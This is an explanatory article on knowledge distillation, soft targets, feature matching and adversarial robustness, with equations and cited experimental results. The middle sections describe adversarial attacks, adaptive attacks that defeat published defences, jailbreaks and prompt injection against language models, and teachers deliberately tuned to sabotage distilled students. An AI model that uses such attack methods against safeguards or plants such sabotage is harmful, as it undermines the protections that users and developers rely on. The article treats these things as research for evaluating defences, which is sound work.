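# Knowledge distillation, feature matching and robustness

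## What are distillation, features and robustness?

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Engineers mostly use it to replace a large network with a smaller one that gives nearly the same answers and costs less to run. A related method compares the vectors, called features or activations, that two networks compute on the way to their answers. A loss that penalises the distance between these vectors is called a feature-matching loss. Developers also use both kinds of training to protect image classifiers from altered pictures and language models from hostile prompts.

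### From an input to a set of probabilities

Take a classifier that sorts photographs into cars, garbage trucks and carrots. A photograph reaches it as a list of numbers $x$, one for each colour value of each pixel. The first layer multiplies that list by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result and sets anything negative to zero:

$$h = \max(0,\; W_1x + b_1)$$

The vector $h$ holds the features. Real networks have many such layers, often with hundreds or thousands of entries each. This one has a single hidden layer with two entries, and for a certain photograph of a car $h = (2, 1)$. An output layer then computes one raw score per class, $z = W_2h + b_2$. These scores are the logits, and here they come to 4 for car, 1 for garbage truck and −2 for carrot. Last comes the softmax function, which makes the scores positive and scales them to add up to one:

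$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The result is 0.950 for car, 0.047 for garbage truck and 0.002 for carrot. A language model's final step is the same, except that its classes are tokens, the words and word fragments that could come next.

Training needs a single number for how wrong the probabilities are, and the usual choice is cross-entropy. For a target distribution $t$ and a model's probabilities $q$,

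$$H(t,q) = -\sum_i t_i \ln q_i$$

When the target is the correct label, $t$ is 1 for car and 0 for every other class, so the sum reduces to $-\ln q_{\text{car}}$, about 0.05 for this classifier. Training computes how the loss changes with each weight (the gradient) and adjusts the weights to lower the loss.

Now let this classifier be the teacher. A half-trained student receives the same photograph, computes features $(1, 1)$ and logits 2, 1 and 0, and so gives the three classes 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Distillation swaps the label for the teacher's whole distribution $p$, known as soft targets. The cross-entropy between the two is 0.46. Even a perfect copy would not bring that to zero, because 0.21 of it is the teacher's own uncertainty, the entropy $H(p,p)$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence leaves that part out:

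$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i} = H(p,q) - H(p,p) = 0.46 - 0.21 = 0.25$$

The KL divergence is zero exactly when the two distributions are equal. Since the teacher stays fixed, its entropy is constant, so minimising the cross-entropy or the KL divergence moves the student's weights in the same direction. A feature-matching loss would compare the features $(2,1)$ and $(1,1)$ instead of the probabilities, giving a squared distance of 1.

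The soft targets contain information that the label does not. The teacher gives "garbage truck" twenty times the probability of "carrot", though both are wrong. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, argue that such ratios contain much of what a network has learned about how to generalise. The three classes here come from their example, in which a BMW has a tiny chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck but a far smaller chance of being mistaken for a carrot.

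### Where the method came from

Distillation began as model compression, before it had its current name. In 2006 Cristian Bucilă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil compressed ensembles, groups of models whose averaged predictions are more accurate than those of any one member but take more computation, since every prediction requires running all of them. They had the ensemble label a large amount of unlabelled data and trained one small neural network on the result. Their networks had about a thousandth of the ensemble's parameters and were often just as accurate. In 2014 Jimmy Ba and Caruana did the same with a deep network as teacher and a shallower, wider one as student, training the student to match the teacher's logits. When a teacher is very confident, its probabilities for wrong answers are so close to zero that they barely affect the cross-entropy, but the differences among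 the logits stay large.

Hinton and his co-authors gave the method its name and a more general form, in which a temperature setting flattens both distributions before they are compared. Matching logits is a special case. They first tested it on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, where a large network made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller network made 146 errors when it learned from the labels alone, and 74 when it also matched the large network's soft targets. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of soft targets, because the 146-error network had no protection against overfitting. Still, the small network closed most of the gap without getting any bigger. The test did not include attacks on the networks, however, and accuracy on ordinary test images is little evidence of how a network performs under attack.

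### Adversarial examples and how to find them

In 2013 Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that a hardly perceptible change to an image could make a network misclassify it. The same change often fooled a second network that had learned from different data. An altered input of this kind is an adversarial example. Formally, for an image $x$ that the model classifies correctly as $y$, it is any valid image $x'$ for which

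$$\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \arg\max_k z_k(x') \ne y$$

The limit $\varepsilon$ and the measure of distance make up the threat model. The most common benchmark uses CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes, with a limit of 8/255. This means each colour value can change by at most 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

Such small changes can be enough because their effects add up across the image. A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers. If the weights leading into one hidden unit average 0.01 in absolute value, an attacker who moves every number by 8/255 (about 0.03) in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the unit's input by about 0.96. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave this explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and used it to develop a one-step attack, which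 computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image and moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps. It starts at a random point within the limit and repeats

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi\left(x^{(k)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(k)}, y)\right)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ moves any value that has strayed outside the limit back to its edge. PGD became the standard test. The share of test images that a model still gets right under a stated attack and limit is its robust accuracy.

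### Adversarial training

The most durable defence uses the attack during training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which searches for the perturbation $\delta$ that most increases the current model's loss. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the perturbed images. In practice, each training step runs PGD on a batch of images and then updates the weights on the perturbed batch.

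Adversarial training needs a strong attack. When Mądry and colleagues trained with the one-step attack at a large perturbation limit, their networks overfitted to its narrow range of perturbations and had no resistance to PGD. When they trained with PGD instead, their CIFAR-10 network scored 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% against the one-step attack and 45.8% against 20 steps of PGD. The same architecture scored 95.2% on clean images after ordinary training, so the more robust network was less accurate on them.

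Adversarially trained models are still less accurate on clean images than ordinary ones. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the adversarially trained models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with ordinary models of the same or similar architecture. On CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 limit, the robust models trailed by 7.6 points of clean accuracy on average. The most robust of them, on a list that runs to 2024, classifies 93.6% of images correctly when they are clean and 75.28% under attack. Part of the remaining gap may be impossible to close. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, which raised the best accuracy under attack to 73.71% in 2024, showed people the attacked images that its model got wrong, and they misclassified many of them too, because a perturbation within the numerical limit can still make an image hard to recognize.

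### Why the attack has to fit the defence

If PGD finds no adversarial example for an image, there may be none, or PGD may have missed it, so robust accuracy measured with an attack is an upper limit on the true figure. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed how loose that limit can be. Their AutoAttack combines two improved versions of PGD with two other attacks, one of which uses no gradients, and counts an image as broken if any of the four succeeds. They tested 49 published models and found lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported in all but one case, and more than 10 points lower in 13 cases. One CIFAR-10 defence kept 89.48% accuracy against the version of PGD that maximises cross-entropy but 0% against the version with a different loss. Gradient masking, in which a defence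 hides the gradients an attack uses without fixing the model's errors, can produce gaps like this. The network from Mądry's group kept 44.04% accuracy against AutoAttack.

RobustBench tests models with AutoAttack, but Croce and Hein offered it as a minimum test. It runs the same way against every model, so it can miss a weakness in a particular defence. An adaptive attack is designed for the defence being tested. For example, if a defence cleans each image with a filter that blocks gradients, the attacker can run the real filter forwards but compute gradients as if it returned the image unchanged. The attacker can also perturb an input until its hidden features match those of an ordinary image from a different class. This attack uses a feature-matching loss, and it gets past many defences that try to detect adversarial examples.

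In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues used adaptive attacks to circumvent all thirteen defences they tested from leading conferences, usually reducing accuracy to that of an undefended baseline. The inventors of nearly all these defences had run their own adaptive tests, but these tended to reuse an attack that had beaten some earlier defence. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive testing cannot be automated.

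Their warning matters for new records such as that of *DIGN* (2026), which uses noise to adapt models that are already robust. It reports 76.11% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, slightly above the leaderboard's best. In Croce and Hein's earlier evaluation, seven of nine results for defences with a random component fell by more than 10 points under stronger tests. Adversarial training has so far survived adaptive attacks, but *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) points out that it scales poorly to large models and does not carry over from one threat model to another.

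Jailbreaks and prompt injections are attacks specific to language models. A jailbreak is a prompt with which a user gets around a developer's restrictions on a model's outputs; the glossary of the US standards institute NIST (2025) defines it similarly. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material that the model reads on a user's behalf, such as an email or a web page, so that the model acts against that user's interests. (NIST calls this form indirect, and also recognises a direct form in which the attacker types the prompt.) Neither attack has a natural counterpart to $\varepsilon$, because the attacker may write anything. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that work.

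The lesson about testing still applies to language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, using reinforcement learning, automated search, gradients and a contest with more than 500 human participants. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of the 12. Many of the original evaluations had relied on fixed lists of old attack prompts, a weaker standard than the one image researchers had already learned to distrust.

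### Four choices behind every matching loss

Nearly all the training methods that copy one network's behaviour into another fit a single template:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[D\left(s_\theta(x_S),\; t(x_T)\right)\right], \qquad \theta \text{ starting from } \theta_0$$

Here $s_\theta$ is a quantity the student computes, $t$ is the corresponding quantity from the teacher, $D$ measures how far apart they are, and $x_S$ and $x_T$ are the inputs to the student and the teacher. Filling in the template takes four decisions.

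A distillation loss can compare the student's and teacher's outputs (probabilities or logits) or their features. In *FitNets*, Romero, Ballas and colleagues (2014) first trained the lower half of a thin, deep student to predict the activations of the teacher's middle layer, then trained the whole student on the teacher's outputs.

In compression, the model that supplies the target is usually bigger than the student, as when Hinton's group distilled ten speech-recognition networks into one. In a defence, it may be a network that is already robust, or a frozen copy of the student from before training began. Using such a copy is a form of self-distillation.

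In ordinary distillation, the teacher and student receive the same image, but their inputs can differ. A defender can give the teacher a clean photograph and the student an attacked version of it, then train the student to match the teacher's response to the clean one. This is a form of consistency training.

Finally, the developer has to choose the student's starting weights. The students in *FitNets* started with random weights, while a developer who wants to protect an existing language model will normally start from that model's own weights. If the student starts as an exact copy of the teacher and both receive the same input, the loss that compares them is zero and so is its gradient, so training on that loss alone changes nothing. Either another loss term has to move the student away from the teacher, or the two models have to receive different inputs.

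## How does a student learn from a teacher's soft outputs?

A teacher's output probabilities are often too concentrated on one class to be useful without adjustment. Hinton and colleagues gave the example of a handwritten 2 to which a good network assigns a one in a million chance of being a 3 and a one in a billion chance of being a 7. For another 2, it might be the other way round. The ratio between these probabilities carries information about the digit's shape, but both are too small to affect training much unless a higher temperature first flattens the distribution.

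### The loss and its temperature

Write $v$ for the teacher's logits, $z$ for the student's and $N$ for the number of classes. Dividing every logit by a temperature $T$ before the softmax gives the teacher's and student's softened probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{v_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{v_j/T}}, \qquad q_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ these are the ordinary probabilities. As $T$ rises, both distributions flatten towards $1/N$ for every class.

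Suppose the teacher's logits for car, garbage truck and carrot are 5, 2 and −1. (These are the logits of the classifier described earlier with 1 added to each, which doesn't change the softmax.) At $T = 1$ the probabilities are 0.950, 0.047 and 0.002. At $T = 4$ the logits shrink to 1.25, 0.5 and −0.25, and the probabilities become 0.59, 0.28 and 0.13. A student can learn from these softer probabilities that the picture shows a car, and that a truck would be a better wrong answer than a carrot. The ranking is the same at $T = 1$, but the car takes up 95% of the target, and a student could get the carrot's 0.002 badly wrong with almost no increase in its loss.

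The full loss adds a term for the true label $y$, computed at $T = 1$:

$$L = \lambda\, T^2\, H\big(p^{(T)}, q^{(T)}\big) + (1-\lambda)\, H\big(y, q^{(1)}\big)$$

The weight $\lambda$ balances the loss on the true labels against the loss on the soft targets. Hinton's group generally got the best results with a much lower weight on the true labels. A small student usually cannot match the teacher exactly, and the label term shifts its errors towards the correct answer. After training, the student runs at $T = 1$.

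The factor $T^2$ comes from the gradient. Since the teacher's probabilities sum to one, the soft cross-entropy $C = -\sum_i p_i \ln q_i$ can be written as

$$C = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_i p_i z_i + \ln \sum_j e^{z_j/T}$$

Differentiating with respect to one of the student's logits gives

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial z_i} = \frac{1}{T}(q_i - p_i)$$

Each logit moves in proportion to the gap between the two probabilities. When $T$ is large compared with the logits, $e^{z_i/T}$ is close to $1 + z_i/T$. If the logits on each side also average zero, then $q_i \approx (1 + z_i/T)/N$, and likewise for $p_i$, so

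$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial z_i} \approx \frac{1}{NT^2}(z_i - v_i)$$

This is the gradient of the squared error between the logits, up to a constant. Caruana's earlier method of matching logits is therefore the high-temperature limit of distillation. The soft term needs the factor $T^2$ because the formula contains two factors of $1/T$. One comes from dividing the logits by $T$, and the other from flattening, which brings the two distributions closer together. Multiplying by $T^2$ cancels both, so a developer can change the temperature without upsetting the balance with the label term.

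The half-trained student from the earlier example has logits 2, 1 and 0. The table gives the gradient of $T^2 C$ with respect to each logit. Training raises a logit with a negative gradient and lowers one with a positive gradient.

| Temperature | Car | Garbage truck | Carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.29 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 4 | −0.68 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| 20 | −0.69 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| High-temperature limit | −0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |

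At $T = 1$ most of the downward push falls on the truck, because the student gives it a probability of 0.245 and the teacher only 0.047. At $T = 20$ nearly all of it falls on the carrot. Relative to each model's average, the student's logits are 1, 0 and −1 and the teacher's are 3, 0 and −3, so the student's truck logit already matches the teacher's and its carrot logit is 2 too high.

Whether a student should try to match the teacher's very negative logits is an empirical question. The teacher's training hardly constrains these logits, so they may be noise, or they may hold something useful. On MNIST, Hinton and colleagues found that every temperature above 8 worked about equally well for students with 300 or more units per layer. With 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked best. Lower temperatures give very negative logits less weight, so this result suggests that a very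 small student does better to ignore the most negative ones.

### The first experiments

In an MNIST experiment by Hinton's group, the teacher had two layers of 1,200 units and trained on digits shifted by up to two pixels. The student had two layers of 800 units and trained on unshifted digits, using the teacher's soft outputs as targets. It made 74 errors, which the group took as a sign that the soft targets had passed on some of what the teacher learned from the shifted digits.

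They then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student made 206 errors on the full test set, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes. Most of these errors occurred because the bias for 3, a constant that the output layer adds to that digit's logit, was too low. After the researchers raised it by 3.5, the student made 109 errors and classified 98.6% of the threes correctly. They chose the 3.5 using the test set, so the corrected results are slightly optimistic. Still, the student could only have learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits. A student trained only on images of 7s and 8s got 47.3% of the test set wrong, or 13.2% after a similar correction.

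The speech experiment was closer to commercial use. The researchers trained ten copies of a network for Android voice search on about 2,000 hours of English, each starting from different random weights, and distilled their averaged predictions into one network of the same size. A single network trained on labels identified the sound in 58.9% of short slices of audio, compared with 61.1% for the ensemble and 60.8% for the distilled network. The single network transcribed 10.9% of words wrongly, while the ensemble and the distilled network each transcribed 10.7% wrongly. The distilled network therefore achieved more than 80% of the ensemble's gain on slices, although the gain on words was small.

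### Why soft targets help

The missing 3s are good evidence for Hinton's explanation that a student learns from soft targets which classes resemble each other. But a student can also gain from a teacher that has learned very little about these resemblances. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization*, Yuan, Tay and colleagues (2019) trained a teacher for a single pass through CIFAR-100, a set of small images in a hundred classes. The teacher classified 15.48% of test images correctly. MobileNetV2, a compact network, scored 68.38% after ordinary training, 70.65% with this teacher and 71.05% with a fully trained version of it. The barely trained teacher therefore gave about 85% of the improvement that the fully trained one did. Students could also improve their teachers when the roles were reversed. ResNet-18, an 18-layer network from a standard family of image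 networks, gained 1.41 points with MobileNetV2 as its teacher.

Yuan's group explained this by comparing distillation with label smoothing, a common way to stop networks from becoming overconfident. Label smoothing takes a little probability from the correct class and spreads it evenly over all classes. At $T = 1$ the two terms of the distillation loss merge into one cross-entropy with a mixed target:

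$$L = H\big((1-\lambda)\,y + \lambda\, p,\; q\big)$$

If $p$ is $1/N$ for every class, this is exactly label smoothing. Label smoothing is therefore distillation from a teacher that assigns equal probability to every class, whatever the picture. Any soft target should have some of the same regularising effect, which limits overfitting.

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, tested the idea on a much larger scale. They trained 4,189 models on images, audio and text, and included a control that replaced the teacher's distribution with a flat one. The control often gave the largest improvement in accuracy or loss, larger than that from real distillation. A student's improvement is therefore weak evidence that it learned anything specific to its teacher.

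The flat target explains only part of the gain. Tang, Shivanna and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Knowledge Distillation*, built artificial targets that each kept only part of what a real teacher provides. One kept the teacher's probability for the correct class and spread the rest evenly over the other classes, which removed any information about which classes are similar. Another kept the similarities between classes but was the same for every image of a class. A ResNet-56 taught a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100, and a ResNet-152 taught a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

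| What the student trains on | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | 72.51 | 76.34 |
| Label smoothing | 73.87 | 76.83 |
| Class similarities only | 74.30 | 76.95 |
| Confidence in the correct class only | 75.08 | 77.00 |
| The two artificial targets averaged | 75.24 | 77.17 |
| The teacher's full soft targets | 75.94 | 77.49 |
| Its largest probabilities, the rest evened out | 76.17 | 77.85 |

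Label smoothing gave about two fifths of the full gain on each dataset. The best results came from keeping the teacher's largest probabilities (25 on CIFAR-100, 500 on ImageNet) and making the rest equal, so most of the smallest ones were probably noise.

The teacher's confidence in the correct class matters because it changes how much each image counts. At $T = 1$, adding the teacher multiplies the gradient on the correct class's logit by

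$$1 - \lambda\,\frac{1-p_y}{1-q_y}$$

Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5 and the student gives the correct class a probability of 0.6. If the teacher gives it 0.95, the gradient keeps 94% of its size, and if the teacher gives it 0.7, the gradient keeps 63%. Images the teacher classifies confidently therefore count for more. With other teachers, the same formula can give hard images more weight. Kim, Ji and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets*, used a network's own predictions from its previous pass through the data as the teacher, and showed that the gradient then shrinks most on images where the network has just improved. The method cut a ResNet-18's error on CIFAR-100 from 24.18% to 20.82%. Label smoothing alone cut it to 20.94%, so the reweighting added very little accuracy for that network, but it added about one percentage point for a larger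 one, DenseNet-121.

There is also direct evidence that distillation and label smoothing work differently. If soft targets acted only as label smoothing, training the teacher with smoothing should not harm the student. In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019), smoothing made an MNIST teacher slightly more accurate but its student much worse, with 0.91% test error against the teacher's 0.59%. Tang and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-100, where smoothing raised the teacher's accuracy from 75.39% to 76.69% and lowered the student's from 76.00% to 75.02%. They showed that smoothing erases the class similarities from the teacher's outputs. *Knowledge Distillation ≈ Label Smoothing* (2023), which rejects the equivalence in its title, found that the two methods usually push a model's confidence in opposite directions on four text-classification tasks. The distilled student took on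 its teacher's level of confidence, whether high or low.

Hinton's group had also suggested a statistical reason for the gain. A label records only one answer, even when a picture could reasonably have several, while soft targets give each answer a probability. The gradient therefore varies less from one example to the next, so a student should need fewer examples. Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues tested this in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) by giving students only part of the teacher's training set. With a tenth of CIFAR-100, students trained on labels scored 35.4%. Soft targets added 25.5 points and label smoothing added 0.4. With the whole dataset, soft targets added 2.1 points and label smoothing added 0.5. Overall, students trained on soft targets needed about a third as much data for the same performance.

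These results rule out label smoothing as the full explanation, but they do not test the variance argument on its own. The teacher had trained on all the images, so its probabilities also carried information from the 90% that the student never saw. Distillation reduced the amount of data the student needed, but not necessarily the computation. In two of three pairs of language models, it used computation less efficiently than ordinary training, because the teacher also has to process every example.

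### How closely students copy their teachers

A student can be more accurate without being a close copy of its teacher. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) measured fidelity, the share of test inputs on which teacher and student choose the same class. Fidelity passed 99% with a small network on MNIST and enough images. On CIFAR-100, they distilled a ResNet-56 into another ResNet-56, which could in principle have become an exact copy, but fidelity stayed below 80% even after they added 50,000 synthetic images. It reached 86% when they used five ResNet-56s together as the teacher and the best of many ways of altering the training images.

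Some of that agreement between student and teacher doesn't come from copying, since two accurate networks will agree on many images simply because both are right. Students of a different teacher often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own students did.

The student fell short mainly because training failed to find the solution that matched the teacher. The student was large enough, and extra training images helped only a little. Even on the images used for distillation, a ResNet-20 student agreed with its ResNet-20 teacher on 79% after 300 passes through the data and on 83% after 5,000. Stanton and colleagues then started students from mixtures of the teacher's final weights and random ones. When a quarter or less came from the teacher, students settled into a different and worse solution, but at 37.5% they agreed with the teacher almost completely. Starting from the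 teacher's untrained weights made no difference to agreement. A defender who wants an exact copy of some behaviour therefore has a large advantage if the student begins as a trained copy of its teacher.

Poor copying can even be useful. A student with the same architecture as its teacher can be more accurate only if it differs from the teacher, and in Stanton's experiment such students became less accurate as their fidelity rose. When the teacher was an ensemble, and so better than any single student, higher fidelity went with slightly higher accuracy. Lanzillotta and colleagues later found a strong positive relation between fidelity and accuracy when students had less data than their teachers. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that distillation made the student's reasoning more similar to the teacher's, but that this similarity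 only weakly predicted the student's performance.

Students also copy some of their teacher's mistakes. Mason-Williams and colleagues compared distilled students with networks trained from the same starting weights without a teacher. Where distillation clearly brought a student closer to its teacher, agreement rose more on inputs that the teacher got wrong than on those it got right. Some of this difference is expected, because good networks already agree with most of the teacher's correct answers, which leaves little room for agreement to rise. Even so, a student can pick up its teacher's particular errors while its overall accuracy looks fine. Copying is also incomplete for properties that accuracy does not measure, so a student can fail to inherit its teacher's robustness.

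### When the teacher is too strong

A student trained on soft targets, which are a teacher's predictions, does not always improve when the teacher is more accurate. Cho and Hariharan (2019), in *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*, trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet with each of three teachers, whose own error rates were 30.24%, 26.70% and 23.85%. The student's error rates were 30.57%, 30.79% and 30.95%, so it got slightly worse as the teachers got better. Training on labels alone gave an error rate of 30.24%, lower than with any of the teachers.

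The researchers traced this to a mismatch in capacity, where a small network cannot represent the large one's solution. On CIFAR-10, a narrow network disagreed with its teacher on 4.05% of test images when the teacher was three times as wide, and on 4.81% when it was eight times as wide. Raising the temperature to 20 did not help on ImageNet, so overconfident teachers were probably not the cause. Distilling first into a medium-sized network and then into the small one did not help either.

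Stopping distillation early helped. When the student trained on labels alone for the last part of training, its ImageNet error fell to 29.01% with the smallest teacher and 29.35% with the largest of the three, both better than training without a teacher. Cutting the large teachers' own training short brought a small further improvement. Distillation helped the student at first but hurt it later, when it no longer had the capacity to satisfy both terms of the loss. The problem occurs only with certain teacher-student pairs and settings. Tang's larger student, for example, gained more than a point on ImageNet from a much deeper teacher.

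Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied the capacity gap in language models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. They measured each model by its cross-entropy on ordinary text, where lower is better. The student's loss $L_S$ followed a formula of this form:

$$L_S = L_T + g(L_T)\left(\frac{A}{n^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{d^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

$L_T$ is the teacher's loss, $n$ is the student's number of parameters and $d$ is the number of tokens in its training text. The remaining letters are constants fitted to the experiments, except $g$, a factor that also depends on how well the student would have done without a teacher. A better teacher lowers the first term, but its distribution is harder to imitate, so $g$ grows, and past a certain point the student gets worse. The formula predicted losses to within about 1%. The teacher's size affected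 the student only through the teacher's loss, so Busbridge's group described the gap as a difference in learning ability, of which a difference in size is a special case.

In the same experiments, ordinary training always caught up with distillation given enough data or computation. Distillation was more efficient only below a threshold that rises with the student's size, and only if the teacher already existed or had other uses. A developer who wants one small model and has no teacher should train it directly. The best temperature was 1, which is lower than the values common for images, perhaps because several next words are often plausible, so a language model's distribution is already softer.

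### From classes to tokens

A language model predicts a new token at every position in a text, so distillation compares two distributions per token and adds up the results. For a prompt $x$ and a text $y$,

$$L = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_S(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

where $\pi_T$ and $\pi_S$ are the teacher's and student's next-token probabilities and $y_{<t}$ is the text so far. The text can come from an existing collection, as it did in Busbridge's experiments, from the teacher or from the student.

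Often a developer can only obtain the teacher's text and not its probabilities, for example when the teacher runs on another company's servers. The student then trains on that text as if it were ordinary data. On average this does the same job, because for text sampled from the teacher

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_T}\big[-\ln \pi_S(y \mid x)\big] = H(\pi_T) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_T\,\|\,\pi_S)$$

and the student cannot change the teacher's entropy $H(\pi_T)$. Each sampled token is only one draw from the teacher's distribution, however, so the student needs more text to learn the same probabilities.

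Both losses use the forward KL, with the teacher's distribution first. Swapping the two distributions gives the reverse KL, and a student too limited to match the teacher will then learn a different approximation. Suppose the teacher gives two good next words a probability of 0.495 each and a wrong one 0.01. One student gives all three words a third. Another gives the first word 0.98 and the other two 0.01 each. The forward KL is 0.36 for the evenly spread student and 1.59 for the concentrated one. It is called mode-covering because it heavily penalises giving a low probability to a word that the teacher rates as likely. The reverse KL is 0.91 for the spread student and 0.63 for the concentrated one. It is called mode-seeking because it penalises giving a high probability to a word that the teacher rates as unlikely. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) describes reverse KL as the usual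 preference for models that generate text, since a model that can produce one good continuation is more useful than one that often produces bad ones.

### Training on the student's own text

A student that trains on the teacher's text never practises continuing its own. When it later makes a mistake, it has to carry on from a kind of text that was missing from its training, and errors can build up. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. On-policy distillation avoids it by having the student write the text while the teacher supplies probabilities at each position:

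$$L = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_S}\left[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_S(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Distillation on the student's text usually uses the reverse KL, although *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) also describes a version that uses the forward KL.

Computing the full sum over the vocabulary at every position takes a lot of memory, and *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) identifies this as a serious bottleneck for long outputs. The most common shortcut looks only at the token $y_t$ that the student actually wrote and treats

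$$r_t = \ln \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \ln \pi_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

as a reward. If the student gave its token 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.8, the reward is 0.47. If the teacher gives it 0.05, the reward is −2.3. Averaged over the student's choices, this equals minus the reverse KL. On-policy distillation is thus a form of reinforcement learning with a score for every token, where ordinary reinforcement learning may provide only one for the finished answer. An intermediate option compares the two models on the student's few most likely tokens.

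Developers have widely adopted on-policy distillation. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo et al., 2026) says that the developers of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 used it after pretraining and reported substantial gains. It also says that Thinking Machines Lab reproduced Qwen3's recipe at a fraction of the cost of reinforcement learning. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a version with several teachers, in which each prompt goes to a teacher that specialises in its subject.

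A stronger teacher can still fail to improve a student, for reasons other than size. Li and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with each of two 4-billion-parameter teachers of roughly equal ability. The better student came from the teacher whose most likely tokens initially overlapped more with the student's, although this teacher scored somewhat lower on the tests. The two teachers' overlap with the student later became similar, but the gap in performance remained. In other experiments, larger teachers from the same training process as the student helped little, but they helped much more after further reinforcement learning taught them something new.

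In one of their experiments, the student was a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already improved through reinforcement learning, and the teacher was the same model from before that training. The student lost all its gains. It fell to the same level when the teacher was a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, even though that teacher had scored slightly higher than the student. On-policy distillation trains a student to match the teacher's token-by-token predictions, and a teacher's test score does not show whether those predictions are better than the student's own. Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Traps and Guards*, deliberately fine-tuned teachers to keep their performance on tasks while causing the students distilled from them to collapse.

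The teacher's probabilities become a poorer guide as the student's text gets longer, because the text may look less like anything the teacher would have written. Li and colleagues found that the quality of the reward fell with length and that instability started in the later tokens before spreading to earlier ones. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) describes the same decline in the teacher's supervision. First training the student on some of the teacher's text prevented several runs from failing, because it brought the two models' likely tokens closer together.

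One recent variant, on-policy self-distillation, uses the same model as both teacher and student. The student's prompt contains only the problem, while the teacher's also includes the correct answer or a worked solution. The student learns to give the tokens it generates the probabilities that the teacher assigns to them. Since teacher and student share their weights, the whole training signal comes from the difference between their prompts.

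## How does matching hidden features differ from matching outputs?

All the losses in the previous section compare probabilities or logits, so the student can compute the right outputs in any way. A feature-matching loss adds a constraint on the student's hidden features. Researchers first used this kind of loss to train students that were too deep to learn from outputs alone.

### FitNets

Romero and colleagues wanted students that were thinner than their teachers but also deeper, and in 2014 such networks were hard to train at all. They picked one hidden layer of the teacher, which they called the hint layer, and one of the student, the guided layer. Both usually sat near the middle of their networks. The teacher's layer was normally wider, so its vector $h_T$ had more entries than the student's $h_S$ and the two could not be subtracted. An extra layer on top of the student, the regressor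 $r$, solved this by turning the student's features into a vector of the teacher's width. The loss is half the squared distance between the two:

$$L_{\text{hint}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\|h_T(x) - r(h_S(x))\big\|^2$$

Training had two stages. The first used this loss to train the regressor and the student's layers up to the guided layer. The second was ordinary distillation, which trained the whole student on the labels and the teacher's soft targets, without the hint loss. The teacher's features therefore affected only the student's weights at the start of the second stage.

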